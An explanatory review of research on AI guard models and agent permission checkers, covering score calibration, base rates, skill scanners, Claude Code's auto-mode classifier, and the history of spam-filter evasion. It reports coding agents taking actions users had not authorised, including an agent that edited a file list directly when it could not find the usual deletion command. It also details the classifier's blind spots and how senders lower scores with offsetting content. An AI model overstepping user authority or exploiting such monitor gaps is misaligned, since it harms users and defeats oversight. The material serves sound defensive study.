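Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares one of these with ResponseGuard, which calculates a score without writing anything. Both check chatbots' responses, including responses about images. ResponseGuard had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning guard gave scores of zero or one 99.8% of the time.

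Scores like these offer almost no choice of threshold. When Na allowed no more than 1% of harmless texts to be flagged, the reasoning guard's recall fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

The reasoning guard's score most likely measures how strongly the verdict follows from what the guard has just written. After several sentences arguing that a response is harmful, "harmful" is almost certain to be the next word, even if the argument is wrong. Running the guard several times and counting the verdicts would probably help little, because when Na had the guard reason again about the same text, its verdict changed only 2.5% of the time.

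Reasoning doesn't always make calibration worse, however. Hu found a calibration error of 0.109 for a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other developers had trained to reason, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary version.

### New datasets

A company that wants to use scores as probabilities needs them to stay calibrated on texts unlike those in the benchmarks. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested this for companies whose privacy rules stop staff from reading users' prompts. They trained a separate model to estimate the probability that a guard's verdict was correct, using 12 of 13 datasets at a time and testing on the one left out.

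For the guard GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the best AUC for ranking correct verdicts above mistakes was 0.78. The guard was right about 37 percentage points more often in the top fifth of scores than in the bottom fifth. But the calibration error was 0.206, only moderately better than the 0.307 from assuming the guard is always right.

The scores could therefore help a company decide which verdicts to check, but not estimate how many were wrong. Faulkner and colleagues advise against reading the scores as estimates of a guard's accuracy in use.

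### New formats and deferred decisions

The format of a text can matter as much as its subject. An attempt to leak private data might appear as a user's request or as one tool call in a long record of an agent's work. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on three benchmarks, covering records of agents' actions and texts that the guard had to judge against a supplied policy. Every publicly available guard it tested had a calibration error above 30% on at least one benchmark.

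The smallest Qwen3Guard model had a calibration error between 2% and 9% on ordinary prompts and responses, but between 39% and 49% on the three new benchmarks. Good calibration on chat messages is therefore weak evidence that a guard's scores will be reliable for tool calls.

Pham and colleagues retrained this model on 1,000 cases, most of which they rewrote in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. During training, they penalised the model for being more confident about one version of a case than its results on the other versions justified, and they penalised underconfidence less heavily. The retrained model, UniGuard, had an average calibration error of 7.9% on the new benchmarks. Without the penalties, the error was about 30%, which temperature scaling reduced only to 18.5%.

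They then used the scores to decide which cases the guard should handle alone and which it should pass to a person or a stronger model. They chose a confidence threshold on their own data, requiring the guard to decide at least 80% of cases, and kept it for the new benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Cases decided, no penalties | Cases decided, with penalties | F1 on decided cases, no penalties | F1 on decided cases, with penalties |
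|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench (agents' actions) | 34% | 73% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 78% | 79.9% | 67.2% |
| DynaBench | 41% | 76% | 85.4% | 82.3% |

With the penalties, the guard decided close to the intended 80% of cases, so a company could predict its reviewers' workload much better. It was less accurate on the cases it decided, but this may be because it decided about twice as many, including harder ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show which version is better at deferring the cases it would get wrong. On PolicyGuardBench, deferring 22% of cases raised F1 only from 64.8% to 67.2%, which suggests that many of the guard's mistakes had high confidence scores.

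Na had a better result with ResponseGuard on more familiar kinds of text. Deferring the least confident half of cases reduced the error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%.

A company can also test a threshold on its own labelled cases, without treating any score as a probability. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases this takes. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that at least 90% of a guard's automatic decisions are correct, and 95% of them actually are. It needs 179 labelled decisions for an 80% chance of passing the test. To get the same assurance for each of 50 tools at once, it needs 450 decisions per tool, or 22,500 in total. If only 91% of the decisions are actually correct, it needs 13,407 per tool.

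### When attacks are rare

A low calibration error can be almost meaningless if a test contains few attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested one of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 models on 838 documents, 60 of which contained planted instructions to spread scams or misinformation. The calibration error was 0.062, which looks good, but the model gave the 60 attacks an average score of only about 0.09.

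Biswas compared scores directly with the share of attacks in each bin. By this measure, a detector that scored every document zero would have had an error of only 0.072, because 7.2% of the documents were attacks. If one document in 1,000 had been an attack, its error would have been 0.001.

Biswas also calculated the error on the attacks alone, 0.907, and described the model as badly miscalibrated on them. But a perfectly calibrated detector can do just as badly on this measure. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are attacks, and the detector gives every document a score of 0.01. That score is exactly right as a probability, but the error on the attacks alone is 0.99. The 0.907 is better evidence that the model failed to detect the attacks than that its probabilities were wrong. Either way, the result is a serious problem for a company relying on the model to block attacks.

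### Converting a score to another base rate

Elkan's correction for base rates matters for guard models because many benchmarks contain about as many unsafe texts as safe ones. For example, suppose a guard model is perfectly calibrated on a test with 1,000 unsafe prompts and 1,000 safe ones, and gives a score of 0.9 to 90 of the unsafe prompts (9%) and 10 of the safe ones (1%).

Now suppose the guard checks a million real prompts, of which 1,000 are unsafe. If nothing else has changed, 9% of the unsafe prompts (90) and 1% of the safe ones (9,990) still score 0.9. Only 90 of these 10,080 prompts are unsafe, so a score of 0.9 now corresponds to a probability of about 0.009.

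The general calculation uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

new odds = odds from the score × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. When the base rate falls from 1 in 2 (odds of 1) to 1 in 1,000 (odds of 1/999), those odds are multiplied by 1/999. The result is 9/999, which again gives a probability of about 0.9%. The table applies the same calculation to other scores from a guard that is calibrated when half the prompts are unsafe.

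| Score | If 10% of prompts are unsafe | If 1% are | If 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

When one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe, a prompt that scores 0.99 has a 9% chance of being unsafe and one that scores 0.999 has an even chance, although the two scores look almost the same.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the calculated precision of one prompt-injection detector falls from 89% when one text in ten is an attack to 7% when one in 1,000 is.

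A temperature chosen on a balanced test can't correct for the base rate, because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5 and so can't turn 0.9 into 0.009. Correcting for the base rate means subtracting the same amount from every logit difference, about 6.9 in this example. LLaDA-Guard also needs this correction, because its formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

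A company can make this correction only if it knows its own base rate of unsafe prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is unsafe, rather than one in 1,000, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 0.09% chance that the prompt is unsafe. The results on new datasets and formats also suggest that real prompts often differ too much from the test prompts for the correction to work.

### From a label to a harm

Even a score that is perfectly calibrated at the right base rate gives only the probability that annotators would call a text unsafe, and what they mean by "unsafe" depends on their instructions. In the seven benchmarks that Hu combined, one set of annotators marked actions as immoral, another rated statements about groups of people for toxicity, and another looked for any of 14 kinds of harm in a prompt and its response. A score of 0.8 could be the correct probability for one of these labels and wrong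 for the others.

Benchmarks can also leave out the hardest cases. Hu counted toxicity ratings of 4 and 5 on a 5-point scale as harmful and 1 and 2 as harmless, and dropped every statement rated 3. A guard could be well calibrated on the remaining statements and still give poor probabilities for borderline ones.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a score that is closer to a real outcome. The model takes the start of a chatbot's response and estimates the probability that the finished response will be unsafe. To train it, Huang and colleagues had chatbots complete each opening 16 times and used the share of unsafe completions as the correct score. If 4 of the 16 were unsafe, the correct score was 0.25.

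In one test, ProbGuard had a calibration error of 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the strongest competitor. The comparison favours ProbGuard because Huang and colleagues trained it to predict the quantity being tested. Another language model decided which completions were unsafe, so ProbGuard's score predicts that model's label and doesn't measure whether anyone would use the response to do harm.

To turn a label probability into a harm probability, a company needs two more numbers: how often texts labelled unsafe lead to harm if it allows them, and how often texts labelled safe do. If q is the probability of the label "unsafe", then

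probability of harm = q × (harm rate for unsafe texts) + (1 − q) × (harm rate for safe texts)

Both harm rates depend on what the system can do. Suppose someone asks a chatbot with no tools to write an insulting poem, and a calibrated guard scores the request 0.9. If such a poem causes harm one time in 1,000 when annotators would call the request unsafe, and never otherwise, the probability of harm is 0.09%. The same guard might score the earlier request to "clean up old branches" 0.02, since annotators would see nothing wrong with it, but the agent in that example had a 25% chance of causing some harm.

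## How far danger depends on authority, environment and access

Programmers use the command "git push" to upload their latest changes to a shared code repository. The upload is routine if the repository is private to their team, but it can publish the company's confidential code if the repository is public. The text of the command often doesn't show which kind of repository will receive the code. In "git push origin main", for example, "origin" is a nickname for an address stored in a settings file on the computer.

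Anthropic used this example to explain a change to Claude Code's auto mode, which now checks whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted repository. A program that scores the push needs to know at least five things:

- who asked for it, because the request may come from the user or from a web page the agent has read
- what that person authorised, because "push this to our repository" covers one upload and "finish the release" may or may not
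- what the agent can reach, because a push to a public repository fails if the agent has no permission to write there
- where the agent's information came from, because the changes may include customer records copied from another system
- whether anyone can undo it, because a team can reverse a bad change to its code but can't recall a password that strangers have copied

Whether an action is allowed can depend on who asked for it. *Ajar* (2026) describes a test in which researchers made an agent propose particular actions by putting instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions an agent works under. Auto mode blocked some of the actions, but allowed all of them when the researchers put the same instructions in the user's message. A risk score based only on the action couldn't produce both verdicts. Yet auto mode is mostly supposed to work this way, since users can authorise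 many things that an agent shouldn't decide by itself.

The same request and command can be safe in one environment and dangerous in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile a program again. The agent proposes "make clean && make". A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes. In one project it deletes only the build folder, while in another it deletes the source code and its entire history.

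### Scoring each use of a skill

Most scanners rate a skill once, before anyone uses it. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rates every use separately. A skill that runs shell commands may be harmless when it lists local files, but dangerous when the agent has just read a planted instruction to collect passwords and send them away.

STARS calculates two scores. The capability score covers what the skill could do in general, based on its permissions, its description and its source. Permission to run code or use a database counts most, and permission to send email counts about a quarter as much. The use-specific score covers how dangerous this call looks now, and has five inputs:

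- risky or destructive intent in the user's request
- sensitive data or recipients in the call
- how trustworthy the earlier tool outputs are
- how risk has built up over the task so far
- whether untrusted data is about to reach something dangerous, such as an outgoing message

STARS then rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. With the default weights,

combined score = 0.55 × capability + 0.45 × use-specific risk.

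Suppose a skill that runs shell commands has a capability score of 0.8. If the user asks for a list of files, the use-specific score might be 0.2, and the combined score is 0.44 + 0.09 = 0.53. If the skill is used after a planted instruction, the use-specific score might be 0.9, which raises the combined score to about 0.85. By default, STARS asks for confirmation or a second review above 0.10 and blocks above 0.70, so it would ask for confirmation or review of the first use and block the second.

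It would still send the first one for review. Capability alone adds 0.44 to the score, so even the most harmless request to this skill would score too high to run without review.

### What context added on unfamiliar attacks

Zhang and colleagues built a test set of 3,000 skill calls, each labeled "allow", "escalate" or "block". They held out 450 calls involving prompt injection, a kind of attack that didn't appear in the training data. Of these, 164 were labeled "block" and counted as high-risk.

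The main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 if all the high-risk calls rank above all the others. A random order scores about 0.364, the share of calls that are high-risk (164 of 450). The table also shows how many of the 45 highest-scoring calls are high-risk.

| Method | Ranking score | High-risk calls in top 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.364 | 16 |
| STARS capability score alone | 0.339 | 4 |
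| Agent Audit, the best scanner without context | 0.380 | 19 |
| User's request and the call's contents | 0.399 | 18 |
| All five use-specific inputs | 0.405 | 24 |
| Combined score | 0.439 | 25 |

The combined score was the best, but its ranking was only about 12% of the way from random to perfect. It would still help a reviewer with time for 45 calls find 25 high-risk ones instead of about 16.

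It's less clear how much the context helped. Adding the history of the task and the sources of its data raised the ranking score by 0.006, which could easily be chance with 450 calls. The context made more difference at the top of the list, which gained six high-risk calls. On 450 calls involving familiar kinds of attack, the combined score's top 45 included 9 high-risk calls, barely more than the 8 or so in a random 45.

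None of these results meas ​ure observed harm. Zhang and colleagues constructed a target score for each call, weighted 65% on its label and 35% on a formula that includes factors such as the type of attack and the skill's permissions. Only calls labelled "block" could reach the high-risk threshold of 0.7, so the ranking results depend only on the labels, while the calibration results also depend on the formula. Even against these targets, the calibration error was 0.289 for the use-specific score and 0.298 for the combined one, far too high for either to serve as a probability.

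### The project around a skill

A skill's context can also explain behaviour that looks alarming in isolation. For example, a skill that reads stored passwords may be part of a well-documented password manager.

*Context Matters* covered 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub, and found that scanners rarely agree. SkillsDirectory reported 6.0% of its skills as suspicious, Skills.sh 23.0% and ClawHub 46.8%. When the researchers examined the repositories around a sample of flagged skills, only 0.52% of them still looked suspicious.

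These percentages have different denominators, so looking at repositories did not cut the flagged share of all skills from 46.8% to 0.52%. The 0.52% is 15 of 2,887 pairs of a skill and a repository that contains it, all from a group that two scanners had already flagged. It excludes ClawHub, the source of the 46.8%, because ClawHub's skills have no GitHub repository to examine.

For each pair, a language model read parts of the skill's instructions, the project's introduction and up to three other files. It judged whether the skill suited the project and whether the project looked malicious. A pair remained suspicious only if the skill matched the project's code and the project looked suspicious and wasn't a security tool. This rule would miss a malicious skill added to a legitimate project.

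Two researchers also checked a random sample by hand. In that sample, 18 repositories were still available, and the researchers judged all of them benign. This fits the main result, but the sample is small. If 15% of the repositories had been malicious, there would still have been about a 5% chance of finding none. The study is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms when they look only at the skill, but weak evidence that only one flagged skill in 200 is dangerous.

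A repository can also keep its reputation after its owner loses control of it. The researchers found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names an attacker could have re-registered. A scanner that had approved one of these skills because its project was reputable would have had to check it again if the project changed hands.

### What auto mode reads

Claude Code's auto mode judges actions during the task, so it can use much more context than a skill scanner. The agent can read files and edit project files without a check, but shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier.

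The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the output because attackers can hide instructions in it. Putting both back made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions, where an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user wanted. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

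If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, a classifier that isn't shown tool output can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a list or invented it.

The original version had more than 20 block rules, in four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside the company
- weakening security, for example by turning off logs
- trusting something without good reason, such as code from an unfamiliar repository
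- bypassing review or interfering with other people's work

Anthropic's current configuration guide sets out the order in which the classifier applies its rules.

- A hard denial blocks the action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending private code or secrets outside the trusted environment.
- A soft denial blocks a destructive action, such as overwriting a repository's history, unless an exception or the user's explicit request permits it.
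- An exception permits a routine action that a soft denial would otherwise block. One of the original exceptions covered installing software packages that the project already lists.
- An explicit request overrides any remaining soft denial, but only if it describes the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites the shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

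Companies can also add fixed rules that block a command before it reaches the classifier. Anthropic recommends these rather than the classifier's own rules for actions that must never happen.

Anthropic changes the rules as it gains experience. Its original block rules covered pushing directly to a repository's main branch, but auto mode now allows this by default in the repository where the agent is working. The change may well be sensible, since many teams routinely push this way, but it means the same push by the same agent to the same place could get a different verdict a few months later.

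The check for public repositories can also miss some of them. The classifier treats a repository as private unless its address or name suggests otherwise, or the conversation shows that it is public. If the agent looks up the repository's status, the result is tool output, which the classifier doesn't read. A public repository with an ordinary name could therefore be treated as private unless the user mentions that it's public.

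### Recognising danger but misjudging consent

Anthropic examined dangerous actions that auto mode had missed in a test of real incidents. In most of them, the classifier correctly identified that the agent was about to do something dangerous, such as delete something or overwrite a shared history, but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push.

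The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so a 17% miss rate means about nine misses, and "most" of them could be as few as five. The finding is still useful, because to avoid these mistakes the classifier needed better judgment of what the user had agreed to, not a better estimate of severity. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

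Anthropic later had a language model grade the severity of harm and the user's consent separately, each from 0 to 10, in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. On the harm scale, 0 meant a fully reversible action on the user's own files, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company. The consent scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

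The second scale distinguishes sessions that a severity score would rate the same. If two agents each delete the same rows from a live database, both actions get a 7 for severity, but perhaps only one of the users asked for the deletion.

Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a harmful action with a severity of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. (Anthropic also compared auto mode with human reviewers in a controlled study, which is better evidence about the reviewers.)

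These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm happens in ordinary ones. They also cover only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and a model assigned the grades. The comparison could be misleading if the safety software flags manual and auto mode sessions differently. Suppose each mode had 10 harmful sessions and the software flagged them all, but it also flagged 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto mode ones. The shares would be 10/159 and 10/417, or 6.3% and 2.4%, although the number of harmful sessions was the same. People may also choose different modes for different kinds of work.

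### 128 ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how auto mode handles consent. They wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete old branches. Some requests named a target, while others were as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". In every case, there were also similar targets that the agent was not supposed to touch, such as a colleague's job with almost the same name.

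The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. The table shows how auto mode handled them.

| | All actions | Actions the classifier checked |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 142 | 91 |
| Of these, allowed | 115 (81.0%) | 64 (70.3%) |
| Authorised actions | 111 | 69 |
| Of these, blocked | 22 (19.8%) | 22 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were file edits, which auto mode allows without running the classifier, and 51 of them were unauthorised. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project's list of files directly, which had the same effect. Anthropic exempts edits because programmers can review them later, but later review is less reassuring when the file controls a running system.

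The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it checked and 32% of the authorised ones, so its verdicts did not help tell the two apart.

Auto mode seemed to react to severity. It blocked 12% of unauthorised actions when the requests involved low-impact systems and branches, and 25% when they involved live systems and shared branches. But the share of authorised actions it blocked rose more, from 9% to 35%. A classifier that responds to higher stakes without information about what the user permitted will block more actions of both kinds.

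Ji and colleagues point out that their 81% can't be compared with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases came from real sessions in which an agent had overstepped by accident, while Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote requests near the limits of what the user had authorised. Their 81% also includes the file edits, whereas Anthropic's 17% measures only the classifier. Even the 70.3% for actions the classifier checked comes from a much harder set of cases. Neither figure gives the miss rate that an ordinary user should expect.

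### Rules that nobody wrote down

In a later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 tasks to find out why the checks fail. They ran the tasks on three coding agents with automatic approval: Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The three products approved between 54% and 93% of unauthorised actions.

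Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The test's answer key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted, but that limit wasn't in the information available to the checker.

This only partly excuses the high miss rates. Anthropic tells its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a checker that followed this rule strictly would have blocked many of these actions.

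Yang and colleagues then stated the limits in each request, for example that the agent could delete only the user's development files from one project. They had each product recheck the same recorded actions.

| Product | Unauthorised actions allowed, original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
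| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, and moving a threshold can't usually reduce both. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorised action.

Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help. With the original requests, Codex allowed 77 of 84 unauthorised actions with its normal checker and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code allowed 10 of 24 with its normal checker and 1 with a stronger one. That number fell only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever Claude Code asked it to reconsider an action, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

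More information about the targets didn't help by itself either. Yang and colleagues gave the actions to nine language models, using the same set-up for each, with increasing amounts of context.

| What the checker could read | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the agent's commands | 58% | 9% |
| Also the output of the agent's tools | 62% | 2% |
| Also each target's current details, such as its owner | 59% | 1% |

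Whether a job belongs to a colleague matters only if the user wants the agent to leave colleagues' jobs alone. A checker that knows this rule still can't apply it to a command that gives only a job number. The models missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations when they knew the limits but couldn't read the tools' output, and 4% when they knew the limits and could read the output.

These results show what checkers can do under ideal conditions. The stated limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas real users would forget some. The Claude Code figures are also unstable because they rest on only 24 unauthorised actions. With the original requests, the same 24 actions produced 13 misses in one round, 10 in another and 16 in a third.

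### Running the command before deciding

Even a clearly permitted command can be dangerous if nobody knows what it will do. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each shell command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and what it tried to send over the network. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the workspace and sends the agent the reason.

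To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The same model acted as approver with three kinds of information.

| What the approver had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
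| Also the effects a model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the effects Caper observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without any approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. An approver that had only the conversation prevented most of this harm, but by treating everything as suspicious. Giving the approver predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than giving it observed effects, but left the false alarms unchanged. The approver could tell the dangerous tools from the harmless ones only when it had the observed effects.

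Caper can't observe everything a tool might do, because the tool might behave differently the second time it runs or detect that it is in an isolated copy. Caper also can't safely try out a git push, because the upload itself is the harm and restoring the workspace wouldn't bring the data back. It therefore keeps the network off and reports the attempted connection, and the approver has to decide whether the destination is acceptable.

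### The price of a score with full context

Supporters of a single score can again reply that one number can reflect all of this context. Caper's approver works roughly this way, since it reads all the evidence and returns a verdict with a confidence.

This reply is correct but incomplete. The evidence is a strong objection to scoring a command or a skill without knowing how someone will use it, but not to giving a single score at the end of the assessment. That score takes more work to produce, however.

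The computing adds little expense or delay. In *Context Matters*, examining a repository cost about $0.0097 per skill, or $0.0021 when the model could reuse earlier work. Caper's isolated copy adds about half a second to each allowed command, and the effects report raises the approver's fees from $0.017 to $0.019 per task.

Getting this kind of context can easily be worth the cost. Suppose one push in 1,000 would go to a public repository and cause a $10,000 leak, and each needless block costs $5. A scorer that reads only the command has to give every push the same 0.001 probability of causing a leak. That is above the blocking threshold of about 0.0005, so the company should block every push, at an average cost of almost $5. If it could reliably look up each destination for one cent, it would block only the dangerous push, and the average cost would fall to one cent per push.

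People's time is likely to cost more. By default, auto mode trusts only the folder where the agent is working and the repositories connected to it. In its guide, Anthropic asks companies to describe their other trusted repositories, storage and internal websites, and to specify where they keep sensitive data and who may receive it. Claude Code can draft these descriptions from the project's files and the agent's recent commands, but someone has to check and update them. A settings file also can't record in advance what a user meant by "clean up" this morning. The agent may have to ask the user, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often that would be necessary.

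Even with full context, a checker that combines everything into one judgement can let lower risk make up for missing permission. Codex's checker rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is, and it made this mistake in one round with the limits stated. It correctly gave 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. For 15 of those 16, its explanation described the action as small, limited or reversible.

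Expected loss would often lead to the same decision. Suppose, though, that an agent wants to cancel a colleague's job, which would cost $2 to restart, and that blocking the action would cost $5 in delays. Judged by expected loss, the agent should cancel the job, even if the user has told it to leave other people's jobs alone. The company could count disobedience as a loss of, say, $100, which would make the score high enough to block the action. But the scorer would still have to judge separately whether the user had forbidden the action. And if the company wants the agent to follow the instruction however inconvenient that is, it needs a fixed rule.

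## What happens when authors try to lower their score

Authors who know that software will score their messages can change the messages. Spammers have done this for more than twenty years, so email provides the longest record of people trying to lower a risk score. Cormack (2008) points out in *Email Spam Filtering* that spammers and filter designers have opposite aims, because spam works only if it gets past the filters built to recognise it.

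### Two ways to score an email

Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter that learns from a user's own mail. It counts how often each word occurs in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 good ones, and doubles the count for good mail to reduce false alarms. It then divides each count by the number of messages of that kind to get a rate, and calculates

spam probability of a word = spam rate / (spam rate + good rate)

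If a word occurs 200 times in the spam and 5 times in the good mail, its spam rate is 200/4,000 = 0.05. Its good rate, with the count doubled, is 10/4,000 = 0.0025. Its spam probability is therefore 0.05/0.0525, or about 0.95. Graham limited every word's probability to between 0.01 and 0.99.

To score a new message, the filter takes the 15 words with probabilities furthest from 0.5 and multiplies their odds. It counts the message as spam if the combined odds are more than 9, which is a probability above 0.9.

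One spam message Graham received scored 0.9027. The words "madam", "promotion" and "republic" each had a spam probability of 0.99, but the message also contained words that are rare in spam, such as "shortest" (0.05) and "sorry" (0.08). Its odds of being spam were about 9.3 to 1, so the filter only just caught it. The name of the programming language "perl" had a probability of 0.01 in Graham's mail. If it had also appeared, it would have replaced the weakest of the 15 words and lowered the message's probability to about 2%.

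A different spam message did get through, because it happened to be full of programming terms and included the name of one of Graham's friends. Most other people's filters would have treated those words as neutral. Graham therefore wanted each filter to learn from one user's mail, so that spammers couldn't tune a single message to pass all of them. *Plan for Spam FAQ* explains that adding random words wouldn't help much either, because neutral words don't get into the top 15.

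The open-source filter SpamAssassin instead adds up the scores of all the rules that match a message, according to its *Adjusting Rule Scores*, and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, 5 by default. Scores can be negative. The scores in this example are invented.

| What the filter finds | Points |
|---|---|
| Subject line in capitals | 1.6 |
| Promise of free money | 2.3 |
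| Link to a suspicious site | 1.9 |
| Text resembles the user's normal mail | −1.2 |
| Total | 4.6 |

The first three rules add up to 5.8, which would make the message spam, but the last one brings it below the threshold.

Graham objected to scoring messages with points because "no one knows what it means" when a filter gives a score, whereas a probability has a clear meaning. But his own filter was a kind of naive Bayes classifier, so its probabilities were probably too extreme. He noticed that few messages got probabilities in the middle of the range, so the threshold he chose hardly mattered.

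### How well the filters worked

*The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reports a test of 53 filters on 318,482 messages. On the public part of the collection, the best filter missed 1.78% of spam when set to lose 0.1% of good mail, and 9.89% when set to lose only 0.01%.

In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam replayed eight months of one person's email, 49,086 messages, through several versions of SpamAssassin.

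| Version | Spam missed | Good mail flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 9.49% | 0.19% |
| Learning component only | 2.10% | 0.17% |
| Both, without the user's corrections | 7.49% | 0.07% |
| Both, with the user's corrections | 1.51% | 0.07% |

The miss rate for the fixed rules rose from about 7.7% to 11.4% over the eight months. The rules hadn't changed, so the spam must have become harder to catch. The filters that learned from corrections did not get worse like this. The combined version cut its miss rate from about 16% to under 3% even when it trained itself without corrections, so the corrections made the most difference early on.

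Both studies gave the filters perfect feedback after each message or each mistake, which no real user provides. Both also used old mail, whose senders had adapted to the filters of the time but couldn't respond to the filters in the test.

### The cheapest change that passes

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a sender. Like Graham's, the filter adds up the evidence from each word. The sender knows how the filter works and looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets a message through. If those changes cost more than delivery is worth, the sender leaves the message unchanged.

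For example, suppose a filter blocks scores above 5 and a message scores 7. The sender could make any of three edits:

- edit A, which lowers the score by 1.5 and costs $1
- edit B, which lowers it by 1 and costs $1
- edit C, which lowers it by 3 and costs $3

Edits A and B together lower the score to 4.5 for $2, so the sender prefers them to edit C. The sender makes both edits if delivery is worth $5, but neither if it is worth only $1. The cost can include lost sales, since a weaker pitch attracts fewer buyers.

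The filter's designer can do the same calculation. When a message looks innocent, the improved filter identifies which spam messages the sender would have changed into this one, and adds the probabilities of those messages to the chance that this one is spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 good ones. The sender gained 20 units for each spam message delivered and lost one unit for each change to it.

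| Filter | Sender's changes | Spam missed | Good mail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipates changes | Adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Anticipates changes | Swaps in synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter missed about a fifth of the spam before the sender adapted and all of it afterwards. Its original error rate did not predict how it would perform against someone who knew how it worked.

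The improved filter also raised fewer false alarms. A skilled spammer would have disguised an obvious spam message, so a message that still looks like obvious spam is more likely to be legitimate.

These tests favoured the improved filter, however, because it had exact information about which changes the sender could make and the penalty for each, while the sender assumed that the filter was still the ordinary one. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting in the version where the sender adds words, the game never settled. The filter began to treat the added words as signs of spam, so the sender stopped using them, and then the filter treated them as innocent again.

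### Harmless content that offsets harmful content

In the test where the sender could only add words, every message kept its sales pitch. The filter still had all the evidence against each message, but the added words outweighed it. This can happen with any score that subtracts points for harmless features.

Averages have the same weakness. In the Palo Alto Networks example, 300 low-risk agents lowered the rating of a platform with two critical agents from "critical" to "high". A sum with no negative points is safer because extra harmless content can't reduce it. But a good rating on one factor can still offset a bad one on another. Under the SkillVetBench formula, a skill with the worst possible rating for irreversible actions and zeros for everything else would score only 1.7 out of 10.

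If nothing can offset a rule, the author has to remove the harmful part or keep the software from recognising it. Auto mode's hard denials are rules of this kind. Anthropic explains that a user can get past one only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

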